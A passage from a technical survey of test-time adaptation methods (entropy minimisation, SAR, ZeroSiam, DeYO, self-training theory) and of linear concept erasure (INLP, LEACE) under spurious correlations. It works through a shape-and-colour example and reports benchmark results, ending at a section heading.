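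The source classifier from the shape-and-colour example illustrates both. On source data, its average entropy is 0.35 and its accuracy is 85%. Multiplying its log-odds by 3 lowers the entropy to 0.13 but changes none of its answers. Adding 10 to the log-odds of label +1 instead lowers the entropy to about 0.002, so the resulting classifier is better than the original by the entropy minimisation objective. However, it gives every input the label +1 with over 99.9% confidence, and its accuracy is 50%.

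Once a model has collapsed, Tent has almost no way to recover it. The derivative −pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H) approaches zero as one class's probability approaches 1, so the updates stop. Han, Na and Hwang (2025) note in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* that the gradient is also zero when all classes are equally likely, but a trained model rarely starts there.

Niu and colleagues observed this pattern when adapting a model to images with Gaussian noise. At the highest severity, the gradient grew sharply, then shrank to almost zero as the predictions converged on one class. At medium severity, the gradient stayed in a stable range and the model worked well. They conclude that some images produce large, misleading gradients that start the collapse.

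### Filtering and sharpness-aware updates

SAR, which Niu and colleagues first published in 2023, tries to keep these gradients from doing damage. Discarding images by gradient size would be the obvious remedy, but gradient sizes vary too much between models and kinds of damage for one threshold to work. Entropy has a known range, so SAR uses it as a substitute:

1. Skip images whose entropy is above 0.4 · ln C. With 1,000 classes, the threshold is 2.76 and the maximum possible entropy is 6.91.
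2. For the remaining images, find the nearby parameters where entropy is highest. To a first approximation, they lie at θ + ρ∇H/‖∇H‖, where ρ is a fixed small distance.
3. Compute the gradient of the entropy there and use it to update the original parameters θ.
4. If a running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low, reset the adapted parameters to their original values.

Steps 2 and 3 are a sharpness-aware update. It moves the parameters towards flat regions, where a small change in the parameters barely changes the entropy, so one misleading gradient does less harm.

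However, the filter can't detect images that the model classifies confidently but wrongly. Chen and colleagues also object that a model can still minimise the entropy of the remaining images by confidently assigning them all to the same class, so filtering makes collapse less likely, but the objective still favours it.

The 2025 extension, SAR², adds two penalties on the representation. Redundancy is the sum of the squared correlations between different entries of the representation, divided by one less than their number. Inequity measures whether the classifier favours a class when it has no reason to:

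inequity = ln C − H(prediction for the average representation)

In the shape-and-colour example, the average input is (0, 0). The original classifier gives each label a 50% probability for this input, so its inequity is 0. The version that adds 10 to the log-odds gives label +1 a probability of almost 100% for the same input, so its inequity is close to 0.69, the maximum for two classes. A penalty on inequity therefore directly counteracts the second shortcut.

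To make this work on single images, SAR² keeps a running average of the representations for each predicted class. It calculates the penalties from these averages, so it can detect a bias towards one class even if the current batch contains only that class. The averages still depend on the model's own predictions, but they change slowly.

The table gives the average accuracy that Niu and colleagues measured on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The second network is a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and uses layer normalisation. In the "by class" columns, images arrive sorted by class. In the "mixed" columns, images with different kinds of damage, 15 in all, arrive together.

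| Method | ResNet-50: single images | By class | Mixed | ViT: single images | By class | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| EATA | 36.5% | 31.6% | 38.1% | 46.6% | 49.9% | 55.7% |
| SAR | 34.5% | 37.2% | 38.3% | 56.3% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| SAR² | 53.8% | 51.7% | 43.3% | 67.4% | 64.6% | 61.2% |

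SAR prevents most of the harm that Tent does, and the penalties on the representation give a further large gain on the ResNet. That gain was even larger when the ResNet adapted to one type of image corruption after another without a reset, with images sorted by class. SAR averaged 27.4% accuracy, which is below the unadapted network, and SAR² averaged 49.3%. SAR² takes 226 seconds for 50,000 images, about twice as long as Tent.

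### Ranked entropy minimisation

Han and colleagues avoid lowering the entropy of every prediction directly. Their method hides parts of an image and uses the fact that hiding more of the object should make the model less certain. A vision transformer computes attention scores, which show how much each patch contributes to its summary of the image. The method hides the patches with the highest scores, in increasing proportions, to make a series of progressively harder images. It then adds two losses for each pair of images in the series:

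- The consistency loss is the cross-entropy between the prediction for the harder image and the prediction for the easier one. Only the harder image's prediction receives a gradient, so it moves towards the easier one's.
- The ranking loss is max(0, H(easier) − H(harder) + m), where m is a small margin. It lowers the entropy of the easier image's prediction only if that isn't already below the other by at least m.

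If a model is equally certain about every version of an image, the ranking loss adjusts it only until the margin is met, whereas Tent would keep lowering the entropy. The method assumes that the patches with high attention scores show the object. If the model attends mainly to the background, the method will hide the background instead.

One study of ranked entropy minimisation tested a vision transformer on the 15 kinds of image damage in ImageNet-C in sequence, without resetting the model in between. Average accuracy was 44.2% without adaptation, 49.0% with Tent, 54.8% with SAR and 60.8% with ranked entropy minimisation. Supervised adaptation reached 64.3%, so ranked entropy minimisation achieved most of the same improvement without labels. Training on plain pseudo-labels worked well at first, but accuracy collapsed at the tenth kind of damage, fog, and was only 0.4% by the end.

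Tent did not collapse in this test. Han and colleagues attribute its stability to a low learning rate, which also limits how much it can adapt.

### An asymmetric design

ZeroSiam penalizes the two shortcuts by comparing two predictions for the same input. It inserts a small linear layer h, called the predictor, between the representation z and the final layer. The predictor initially passes z through unchanged.

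1. Compute the ordinary prediction p_r from z, and a second prediction p_o from h(z).
2. Compute the loss H(p_o) + D(p_o, p_r), where D measures how much the two predictions differ (the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions).
3. Treat p_r as fixed, and update the predictor and the normalisation parameters to reduce the loss.
4. Use p_r as the model's answer.

The design is asymmetric because only p_o passes through the predictor and receives gradients. A single linear layer can quickly learn to scale up the logits or favour one class. When the predictor does so, p_o moves away from p_r and D increases, which limits the shortcut. Chen and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the training dynamics, that the entropy of p_o stays above a positive minimum, so the predictions don't become completely certain.

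A vision transformer adapted with Tent reached 47.3% accuracy on images sorted by class. A fixed predictor with small random changes raised this to 60.7%, and a learned predictor raised it to 64.1%, so most of the gain came from the asymmetry the predictor creates rather than from training it.

The table shows averages over five networks on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. For the last column, Chen and colleagues used each method to adapt only to images that the original network had misclassified, then tested on the full dataset.

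| Method | Shuffled images | Sorted by class | Adapted only to misclassified images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Tent | 33.5% | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| EATA | 47.5% | 40.7% | 33.5% |
| SAR | 38.0% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| ZeroSiam | 50.1% | 52.9% | 52.0% |

The last column is surprising because every pseudo-label starts out wrong. The updates may correct for damage that all the images share, which would help even when individual labels are wrong. If so, the result would be specific to shifts with a shared, correctable effect, such as noise or blur.

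ZeroSiam and SAR² come from overlapping groups of researchers and perform similarly. On images sorted by class, the vision transformer scored 64.1% with ZeroSiam and 64.6% with SAR². SAR² had a clearer lead on images with mixed types of damage, scoring 61.2% to ZeroSiam's 57.1%, but ZeroSiam took no longer to run than Tent.

Chen and colleagues also applied ZeroSiam to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, by minimising the entropy of its token predictions while it solved mathematics problems. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.62% to 28.56%, compared with 25.36% for Tent. Over half of the gain came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 3.33% to 13.33%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to three more correct answers, and the overall result is weak evidence that the method improves reasoning.

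### Adapting a frozen network

The methods that use gradients so far change parameters of the original network. Dip and Etemad (2026), in *SPeaR*, leave all of these fixed and insert a scale and a shift for each channel at chosen points in the network:

adjusted value = γ · (original value) + β

Each γ starts at 1 and each β at 0, so the network initially behaves as before. The method learns as few as 64 numbers on a small network and about 4,600 on a vision transformer. It has three losses:

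- The entropy loss is the amount by which the batch's average entropy exceeds a threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The method skips a batch that is already below the threshold.
- The diversity loss penalises an average prediction that is far from equal across classes.
- The anchor loss penalises moving γ away from 1 and β away from 0, most heavily in the later layers, where small changes affect the logits most directly.

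Dip and Etemad found that repeatedly lowering the entropy of confident predictions made their method overfit to its own mistakes. SPeaR therefore skips the batches that the model is most confident about, while EATA and SAR skip the images it is least confident about. The two policies can be used together, the first to determine whether a batch needs correction and the second to select which images to learn from. Both depend on a threshold that someone must choose without target labels.

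Removing the diversity loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.0% to 41.3%, below the unadapted network's 56.9%. Like SHOT's second term, this loss assumes that classes are about equally common, so it could push predictions in the wrong direction on images sorted by class.

SPeaR also blends the source and batch statistics in normalisation layers instead of using the batch statistics alone. This should help most with small batches, which give noisy estimates. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation scored 19.2% without adaptation. With batches of four images, it scored 34.1% with SPeaR and 21.5% with Tent. With batches of 256, the scores were 45.2% with SPeaR and 38.8% with Tent. Another method, ROID, was slightly better than SPeaR at a batch size of 16 (40.3% to 39.1%), and SAR was better than SPeaR on a vision transformer with batches of four.

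The new scale and shift worked best near the start of the network. Adjustments there moved the intermediate values further from those of undamaged images, but later layers produced a final representation closer to that of undamaged images. Placing the scale and shift near the end gave lower accuracy, even when Dip and Etemad trained a new linear classifier on the representation, so some of the information needed for classification was already harder to recover at that point in the network.

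## Why confidence fails as a guide under spurious correlation

Entropy minimisation can work well on corrupted images, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. The case for entropy minimisation assumes that the model's confident predictions on the target data are mostly right, and that making the model more confident in a prediction strengthens the features behind it, which helps on other inputs that share those features.

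It is plausible that confident predictions are mostly right under noise or blur. Such damage weakens the evidence in an image but rarely creates strong evidence for a particular wrong class, so the model tends to stay confident on the least damaged images. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent's advantage over the other methods they tested was largest in the noisiest conditions, so low starting accuracy is not an obstacle in itself.

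When a spurious correlation changes, the wrong feature can make a model very confident. Confident predictions are then no longer a reliable sign of correctness, but each update still strengthens the features behind them, so it strengthens the wrong feature. In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee and colleagues sorted the worst group of Waterbirds images by entropy and found that the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. They also made heat maps of the image regions behind some extremely confident predictions. These regions were mainly on the bird when the network was right and more on the background when it was wrong.

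### One gradient step on the shape-and-colour example

The calculation that follows is original, as are the later ones on the same example. The source classifier's log-odds for label +1 are a = 1.10 s + 1.73 c, and the sigmoid function converts them to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The derivative of the entropy with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −a, and the derivative of p with respect to a is p(1 − p). A gradient step of size 1 that lowers the entropy therefore changes each feature's weight by the average, over the target inputs, of

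a · p(1 − p) · (value of the feature)

Tent adapts the scales and shifts in normalisation layers instead of these weights, but giving each feature its own adjustable scale would produce changes with the same signs.

Colour determines every prediction, so a always has the same sign as c, and every input increases the weight on colour. An input increases the weight on shape if shape and colour agree, and decreases it if they conflict.

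| | Shape and colour agree | Shape and colour conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the predicted label | 94% | 65% |
| Accuracy in the source | 94% | 65% |
| Accuracy in the target | 25% | 4% |
| Share of source inputs | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Share of target inputs | 30% | 70% |
| Size of a · p(1 − p) | 0.149 | 0.144 |

On the target, the two weights change by:

- colour: 0.30 × 0.149 + 0.70 × 0.144 = +0.145
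- shape: 0.30 × 0.149 − 0.70 × 0.144 = −0.056

With the source mixture of inputs, the weight on shape would instead rise by 0.054. The two cases use the same classifier and update rule and differ only in the share of inputs with conflicting features.

If the steps are small, the weight on shape reaches zero after about 14 units of time (the number of steps times the step size) and then becomes negative. By that point the average entropy has fallen from 0.52 to 0.11, but accuracy is still 10% because colour determined every answer from the start.

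Confident predictions in this example are still more accurate than unconfident ones (25% compared with 4%), so confidence can be correlated with accuracy and still be a poor guide. The entropy filter in EATA and SAR would keep only the inputs where the features agree, because their entropy of 0.21 is below the threshold of 0.28. Both weights would then rise by the same amount, so the weight on shape would no longer fall. But colour would still decide every prediction, and three quarters of the predictions the method reinforced would be wrong.

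### The harmful-sample condition

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when adapting to a single input does harm. They assume a linear classifier that receives an image's underlying factors, such as shape and background, as a vector v. They call an input harmful if adapting to it reduces the gap between the average logit of target inputs with label +1 and that of target inputs with label −1. The derivation has three steps:

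1. Let ŷ be the predicted label of input x. A gradient step on x changes the weights by k · ŷ · v(x), where k is a positive number (the step size times |a| · p(1 − p)).
2. The logit of any other input x′ therefore changes by k · ŷ · v(x) · v(x′).
3. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average factors of target inputs with labels +1 and −1. Averaging over each class, the gap between the mean logits changes by k · ŷ · v(x) · (m₊ − m₋).

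So x is harmful if

ŷ · v(x) · (m₊ − m₋) < 0

In the running example, m₊ is (0.5, −0.8) and m₋ is (−0.5, 0.8), so their difference is (1.0, −1.6). The condition gives 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 for an input whose features agree and −1.0 − 1.6 = −2.6 for one whose features conflict, so every target input is harmful.

Entropy can't identify harmful inputs because it depends only on the logit, which combines all the factors into one number. Suppose shape and colour could vary in strength. An input with a shape of strength 2 and no colour would have a logit of 2.2, and so would one with a colour of strength 1.27 and no shape. The two inputs would have the same entropy, but the condition would give +2.0 for the first and −2.0 for the second.

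The condition explains failures but can't directly prevent them, because computing m₊ and m₋ requires target labels. A misclassified input can still be helpful. If colour were unrelated to the label in the target, m₊ − m₋ would be (1.0, 0), and every input whose features agree would be helpful, including the quarter of them that the classifier gets wrong. This may partly explain why ZeroSiam improved accuracy on damaged images even when it adapted only to misclassified ones.

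### Selecting inputs by destroying the object

Lee and colleagues propose a method called DeYO (Destroy Your Object), which estimates how much each prediction depends on the object's shape. Its score is the pseudo-label probability difference (PLPD). For each image, DeYO does the following:

1. Compute the prediction and its entropy. Skip the image if the entropy is above 0.5 · ln C, where C is the number of classes.
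2. Cut the image into a 4 × 4 grid of patches, shuffle them, and compute a second prediction. Shuffling breaks up the object's outline but keeps the colours and textures within each patch.
3. Calculate PLPD = p(ŷ | original image) − p(ŷ | shuffled image), where ŷ is the class predicted for the original. Skip the image if the score is below a threshold.
4. Minimise the entropy of the remaining images, giving each the weight exp(E₀ − H) + exp(PLPD), where H is its entropy and E₀ is a constant.

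For example, if a network gives an image a 95% probability of "waterbird" and still gives 90% after shuffling, the score is 0.05. The background probably produced the prediction, so DeYO skips the image. If the probability drops to 30%, the score is 0.65 and DeYO adapts to it.

The second prediction adds little running time. DeYO took 114 seconds for 50,000 images, compared with 97 for EATA and 86 for Tent on the same hardware.

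### Results on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

The table shows the accuracies that Lee and colleagues measured with a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST and a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

| Method | Colored MNIST: worst group | Colored MNIST: average | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 20.05% | 63.40% | 64.90% | 83.16% |
| Tent | 9.80% | 57.06% | 54.14% | 82.95% |
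| MEMO | 6.23% | 63.77% | 50.47% | 82.34% |
| EATA | 17.98% | 60.81% | 52.38% | 82.38% |
| SAR | 12.36% | 58.37% | 53.41% | 82.60% |
| DeYO | 67.39% | 78.24% | 73.92% | 87.42% |

Average accuracy alone would hide most of the harm. On Waterbirds, Tent lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points but worst-group accuracy by almost 11. On Colored MNIST, MEMO slightly raised average accuracy but reduced worst-group accuracy by more than two thirds. MEMO's failure makes sense, because the model will give the same wrong answer for copies of an image that keep its colour or background.

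Only DeYO improved on the worst-group accuracy of the unadapted networks. Its 73.92% on Waterbirds is still far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by retraining the last layer with group-balanced labels, although their network also started with higher worst-group accuracy.

The comparison has no row for new normalisation statistics alone, so it doesn't show how much of Tent's loss comes from lowering entropy. Lee and colleagues isolate the choice of images better in a second Waterbirds experiment, which adds parts of DeYO to Tent one at a time. (The paper labels these results as averages, but they match its worst-group figures.)

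| Version | Waterbirds worst group |
| --- | --- |
| Tent | 55.29% |
| Tent with the entropy filter | 54.87% |
| Tent with the PLPD filter | 66.58% |
| DeYO | 73.14% |
| DeYO without the entropy filter | 75.95% |

Filtering by entropy gave no benefit on its own and cost DeYO almost three points. Filtering by PLPD alone added more than 11.

Lee and colleagues changed some settings by dataset, turning off the entropy filter for Colored MNIST and multiplying DeYO's learning rate by five on Waterbirds because DeYO skips so many images. The exact PLPD threshold matters less. Every tested value from 0.2 to 0.7 gave a worst-group accuracy between 71.7% and 74.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 58.8% for a threshold of zero.

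On ImageNet-C, which has no deliberate spurious correlation, DeYO averaged 48.6% accuracy, only 0.8 points above EATA. PLPD still helped separate correct predictions from wrong ones when entropy was low. Among low-entropy images with heavy Gaussian noise, the unadapted network was right on 49.1% of those with high PLPD and 33.5% of those with low PLPD.

### What the score assumes

PLPD is useful only if shape is the causal feature and the transformation destroys it while leaving the non-causal feature intact. When Lee and colleagues replaced patch shuffling with alterations that preserve the object, DeYO's worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 65.51% to 4.19%. Covering the centre of the image worked about as well as shuffling on Waterbirds, where the bird is always in the middle, but it would fail for objects near the edge.

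DeYO's score can be too low or too high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a correct prediction based on a small local detail survives shuffling, so DeYO may discard a useful image. This could be a problem for tissue slides, where the appearance of individual cells matters more than the overall layout. The score can be too high when the non-causal feature has a shape of its own. Shuffling an ImageNet photograph breaks up a bird feeder as well as a hummingbird, so a prediction of "hummingbird" based entirely on the feeder could get a high score.

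The running example shows that even a perfect transformation does not guarantee that adaptation will help. Suppose shuffling sets shape to zero and leaves colour unchanged. When the features agree, shuffling lowers the probability of the predicted label from 94% to 85%, for a score of 0.09, and when they conflict, it raises the probability from 65% to 85%, for a score of −0.20. The inputs whose features agree score higher, as intended, but they still meet the harmful condition (−0.6). With the threshold of 0.5 that Lee and colleagues used on Colored MNIST, DeYO would select no inputs, and accuracy would stay at 10%.

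Inputs whose features agree become helpful once colour matches the label more than 25% of the time in the target. When it matches 50% of the time, the condition gives +1.0 for inputs whose features agree and −1.0 for the others, so PLPD separates helpful inputs from harmful ones exactly. Waterbirds resembles this case, because in its test set the background is unrelated to the type of bird.

On Colored MNIST, colour matches the label only 10% of the time at test, as in the running example, but the version Lee and colleagues used apparently leaves out the random label flips, so shape completely determines the label. This changes m₊ − m₋ to (2.0, −1.6), and inputs whose features agree become helpful (+0.4). The network also started at 63.40% average accuracy, so it must already have followed shape on many images whose colour was misleading. DeYO therefore had good examples to select, unlike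 in the running example.

In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026) compared the model's predictions on the images DeYO selected with the true labels on four datasets. Overall, only about 60–70% of the predictions were right. On PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, DeYO adapted to 28% of the test images, and the model had classified only about half of those correctly. They suggest that shuffling is a poor test where predictions depend on texture or fine detail. A wrong prediction isn't necessarily harmful in the sense defined above, so these figures don't measure harm directly.

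DualTTA adds a second alteration that changes an image's style but is meant to preserve its content. It randomly perturbs the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early layer of the network. If shuffling changes the prediction a lot and the style change has little effect, DualTTA treats the prediction as probably correct and lowers its entropy. If the opposite is true, it treats the prediction as probably wrong and raises its entropy.

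Raising entropy would help in the running example. If the style change flips colour, the probability of the predicted label falls by about 60 percentage points for every input, far more than when shape disappears, so DualTTA would treat every prediction as probably wrong. If we ignore how the method weights individual inputs, its update reverses Tent's, lowering the weight on colour by 0.145 and raising the weight on shape by 0.056. However, repeating this update can only make the two weights equal. At that point, inputs with conflicting features have a 50% probability of each label, so entropy is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. The method also depends on choosing a style change that affects the non-causal feature but not the causal one.

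Even with better selection, entropy is still an unreliable measure of progress, because models with almost the same entropy can differ by more than ten points in accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) ran DeYO with different random seeds on blurred images that arrived one at a time. One run ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, and another with an entropy of 0.241 and an accuracy of 34.6%. The experiment did not test spurious correlations.

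### When self-training drops a spurious feature

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that training a classifier on its own predictions can completely remove its reliance on a spurious feature, rather than reinforce it. They study a linear classifier with the score w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂. The signal x₁ determines the label. The spurious feature x₂ correlates with the label in the source domain, but in the target domain it is Gaussian noise, independent of the signal and the label.

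The method minimises the average of exp(−|score|), which approximates entropy and is easier to analyse, and rescales the weights to length 1 after each step. With this loss, entropy minimisation is the same as training on pseudo-labels that the method recomputes after every step.

The objective doesn't distinguish x₂ from x₁, so it may seem surprising that the weight on x₂ should shrink. For a fixed signal, the spurious feature adds noise to the score. Suppose, as a simplified case, that it adds +1 or −1 with equal probability:

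| Score from the signal alone | Average of exp(−\|score\|) without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.077 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

When the signal is strong, removing the noise lowers the objective, so training reduces w₂. When there is no signal, noise moves the score away from zero and makes the model more confident, so training increases w₂. The net change in w₂ depends on how many target inputs have a strong signal.

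The main theorem makes three assumptions in addition to the independence of x₂:

- The signal forms well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and neither too wide nor too narrow.
- The starting classifier puts substantial weight on the signal (w₁ has a length of at least ½) and has a low average loss on the target.
- The starting classifier relies little on the spurious feature. The variance of w₂ · x₂ must be below a small limit, for which Chen, Wei and colleagues give 0.03 as a workable value, and lower still for some cluster shapes.

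The length of w₂ then falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the guarantee requires a number of unlabelled examples proportional to 1/ε⁴, so reducing ε tenfold requires 10,000 times as much data. A second theorem covers the simpler case where the signal is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class. In this case, self-training converges to the best possible classifier if the starting error on the target is low enough.

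Without the assumption about clusters, a low average loss does not prevent w₂ from growing. Chen, Wei and colleagues give an example in which the model classifies most inputs correctly and with extreme confidence, but a few inputs have almost no signal. The confident inputs have gradients close to zero, so the few uncertain ones determine the update and increase w₂.

In experiments with neural networks on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, each digit had its own shade in most source images, but shade was unrelated to the digit in the target images. When shade matched the digit with 95% probability in the source, self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. At 97%, the network relied more on shade, and self-training lowered target accuracy from 72% to 67%.

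In a two-class version of the task, self-training raised accuracy from 94% to 96%, correcting 349 images and introducing 86 new errors. The theory predicts that self-training moves the network's average score for a given digit across colours away from zero and reduces the spread of those scores. Both changes occurred for 9,251 of 10,000 test images.

For CelebA, the network learned to predict gender from source images in which every man was blond and no woman was. Self-training on 57,000 unlabelled target images raised target accuracy from 81% to 88%. The theorem requires hair colour to be independent of the label in the target data, but the target images kept CelebA's natural association, in which blond people are mostly women. Training also continued on the labelled source images, which test-time adaptation doesn't allow.

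### How both results can hold

The harmful-sample condition and the theorem are consistent because they describe different starting points. The next table shows one entropy-minimising step on the shape-and-colour example for the source classifier, which follows colour, and for a second classifier, which follows shape because its weights are 3 on shape and 1 on colour.

| Weights on shape and colour | Colour matches label in target | Starting accuracy | Change in shape weight | Change in colour weight |
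| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10 and 1.73 | 10% | 10% | −0.056 | +0.145 |
| 1.10 and 1.73 | 50% | 50% | +0.002 | +0.146 |
| 3 and 1 | 50% | 75% | +0.140 | −0.070 |
| 3 and 1 | 10% | 75% | +0.168 | −0.126 |

When colour is unrelated to the label, the source classifier's weight on colour still rises and its weight on shape barely changes. For the classifier that follows shape, the weight on colour falls in both targets, and it falls faster when the correlation reverses. This classifier is least confident on inputs where colour and shape conflict, and it can become more confident on them by relying less on colour.

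The theorem doesn't apply directly because the features here are binary, but the same mechanism operates. The source classifier is also far outside the theorem's limits. With its weights scaled to length 1, colour contributes a variance of 0.71 to the score, compared with the suggested limit of 0.03.

Lee and colleagues consider the theorem's setting impractical because it requires an accurate source model and, as they describe it, a spurious feature that is absent from the target. The theorem actually allows the feature to be present in the target as long as it is unrelated to the label. Lee and colleagues' own Waterbirds test set meets that condition, and the unadapted network's average accuracy was 83%, yet Tent still lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points. The network may have relied too heavily on the background for the theorem to apply. Chen, Wei and colleagues also used a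 different procedure, making up to 300 passes over the target data, whereas Tent processes each batch once.

More recent work on a related problem also finds that confidence can sometimes help. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a strong pretrained model trained on a weaker model's pseudo-labels. It proposes retraining the strong model on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that gives less weight to pseudo-labels to which the model assigns low probability. The paper highlights two settings where this can help. In one, the labelled data contain a strong spurious correlation and the unlabelled data contain none, much as in the theorem. In the other, the labelled data are balanced and the unlabelled data contain the correlation. Neither setting includes a correlation that reverses between the two datasets, as colour does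 in the running example.

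## Erasing a labelled attribute from a trained representation

Methods that rely on confidence can only estimate which predictions depend on a non-causal feature. If source examples are labelled with that feature, such as the colour of each digit, a developer can use the labels to find where the representation encodes it and remove it. Unlike last-layer retraining, erasure changes the representation itself and doesn't need group-balanced data.

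### Attributes as directions

Most erasure methods assume that a network encodes an attribute along one or a few directions in representation space, and that removing variation along those directions erases the attribute. The idea comes from work on word embeddings (vectors that represent words), where researchers looked for gender in differences such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she".

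There is good evidence that such directions matter. Neuhaus and colleagues matched directions to 322 spurious features in ImageNet and built a correction, SpuFix, that subtracts any increase one of these directions causes in its class's score. This made a range of classifiers rely less on the spurious features, with a negligible effect on test accuracy. However, a person chose the directions because they were interpretable, so the result doesn't show how many spurious features lack a direction, or how much of each feature lies outside its direction.

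In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found that removing hand-picked directions leaves much of an attribute in place. After they removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man", a linear classifier could still identify the gender association of words with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten directions learned from labelled words lowered this to 54.4%, and removing 35 lowered it to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0% after the 35 were removed, so part of the encoding was not linear.

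They conclude that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but that number depends partly on their algorithm. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 projections with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed other relations between words less.

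### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It repeatedly trains a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation:

1. Train a linear probe for the attribute. For an attribute with two values, its weights form one vector w.
2. Replace every representation z with z − w(w · z)/‖w‖². This removes the component along w, so the probe gives every input the same score.
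3. Train a new probe on the edited representations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no new probe does better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Retrain the network's last layer on the result.

Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to erase the writer's race, inferred from dialect, from representations of tweets, and then predicted the tweets' sentiment. When race and sentiment were unrelated, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones came from speakers of African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some loss is expected, because race helps to predict sentiment in such data. But 67% is well below the 75% accuracy after erasure on the balanced data, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment as well.

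### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the repeated probes with a formula. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, relies on a theorem that these three statements about a representation z and an attribute a are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor of a from z has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.
- The average representation is the same for every value of a.
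- Every entry of z has zero covariance with a.

If the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute, no linear predictor of the attribute does better than the best constant prediction under a convex loss. Among inputs that share a value, the average loss is at least the loss of the average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction for the average representation. Since this is the same for every value, predicting it for every input does at least as well. Conversely, if the attribute a is coded as 0 or 1 and its covariance with the representation z isn't zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the best constant prediction is −Cov(z, a), so a small step away from the constant lowers the loss.

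Let δ be Cov(z, a), μ the mean of z and Σ its covariance matrix. For an attribute with two values and an invertible Σ, the LEACE edit is

r(z) = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The term in square brackets is the best linear prediction of the attribute from z, up to a constant. LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ in proportion to that prediction.

Many linear edits with an added constant give zero covariance between the representation and the attribute. Among them, LEACE has the smallest average squared distance between the old and new representations, even if the distance puts different weights on the entries or their combinations. INLP uses orthogonal projections, which move each vector to the nearest point in a fixed subspace. Zero covariance determines only which direction an edit must remove, not where the vectors end up, so LEACE can change them less. A common shortcut subtracts each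 vector's component along an attribute's direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this equals LEACE when the entries have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with one another.

An edit that moves a representation only a small distance can still remove useful information. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore require the edit to preserve the representation's covariance with the task label. The benefit is limited, because they also prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either of two projections that remove the same directions. The choice of projection matters when the last layer stays frozen or is retrained with a penalty on its weights.

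### Erasing colour in the shape-and-colour example

The calculations on this example are original. In the source, shape s and colour c have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.35, so δ = (0.35, 1). Colour is itself an entry of the representation, so the best linear prediction of colour is c, and LEACE subtracts (0.35c, c):

(s, c) → (s − 0.35c, 0)

The covariance between the edited feature and colour is 0.35 − 0.35 = 0. The average squared change is 1.12, compared with 1.22 for an orthogonal projection that removes the same direction.

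After the edit, the original last layer computes log-odds of 1.10(s − 0.35c), which always have the same sign as shape. Accuracy rises from 10% to 75% in the target but falls from 85% to 75% in the source.

However, the edit does not erase colour in the target. Shape and colour have a correlation of −0.40 there, so the edited feature's covariance with colour is −0.40 − 0.35 = −0.75. A linear classifier trained on target images could recover colour with 70% accuracy by predicting the sign opposite to the edited feature's. The guarantee holds only for the distribution on which the developer computed the covariances, and repeating the calculation for the target would require colour labels there.

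Even on the source images, the theorem limits loss rather than accuracy. The sign of the edited feature matches colour for 67.5% of them. But the feature's magnitude is 1.35 when its sign is wrong and 0.65 when it is right, so giving it any weight increases the average loss.

Sampling error weakens the guarantee even without a shift. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses erasers fitted to a finite sample. Such an eraser removes the difference between the groups in that sample, which is the true difference plus noise, so some separation remains in the wider population.

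INLP does worse on this example. An ideal first probe puts all its weight on colour, and removing that direction leaves only shape, which is what the task needs. But shape still predicts colour 67.5% of the time in the source, so INLP trains another probe and removes shape too, leaving nothing in the representation.

### Probes that use task features

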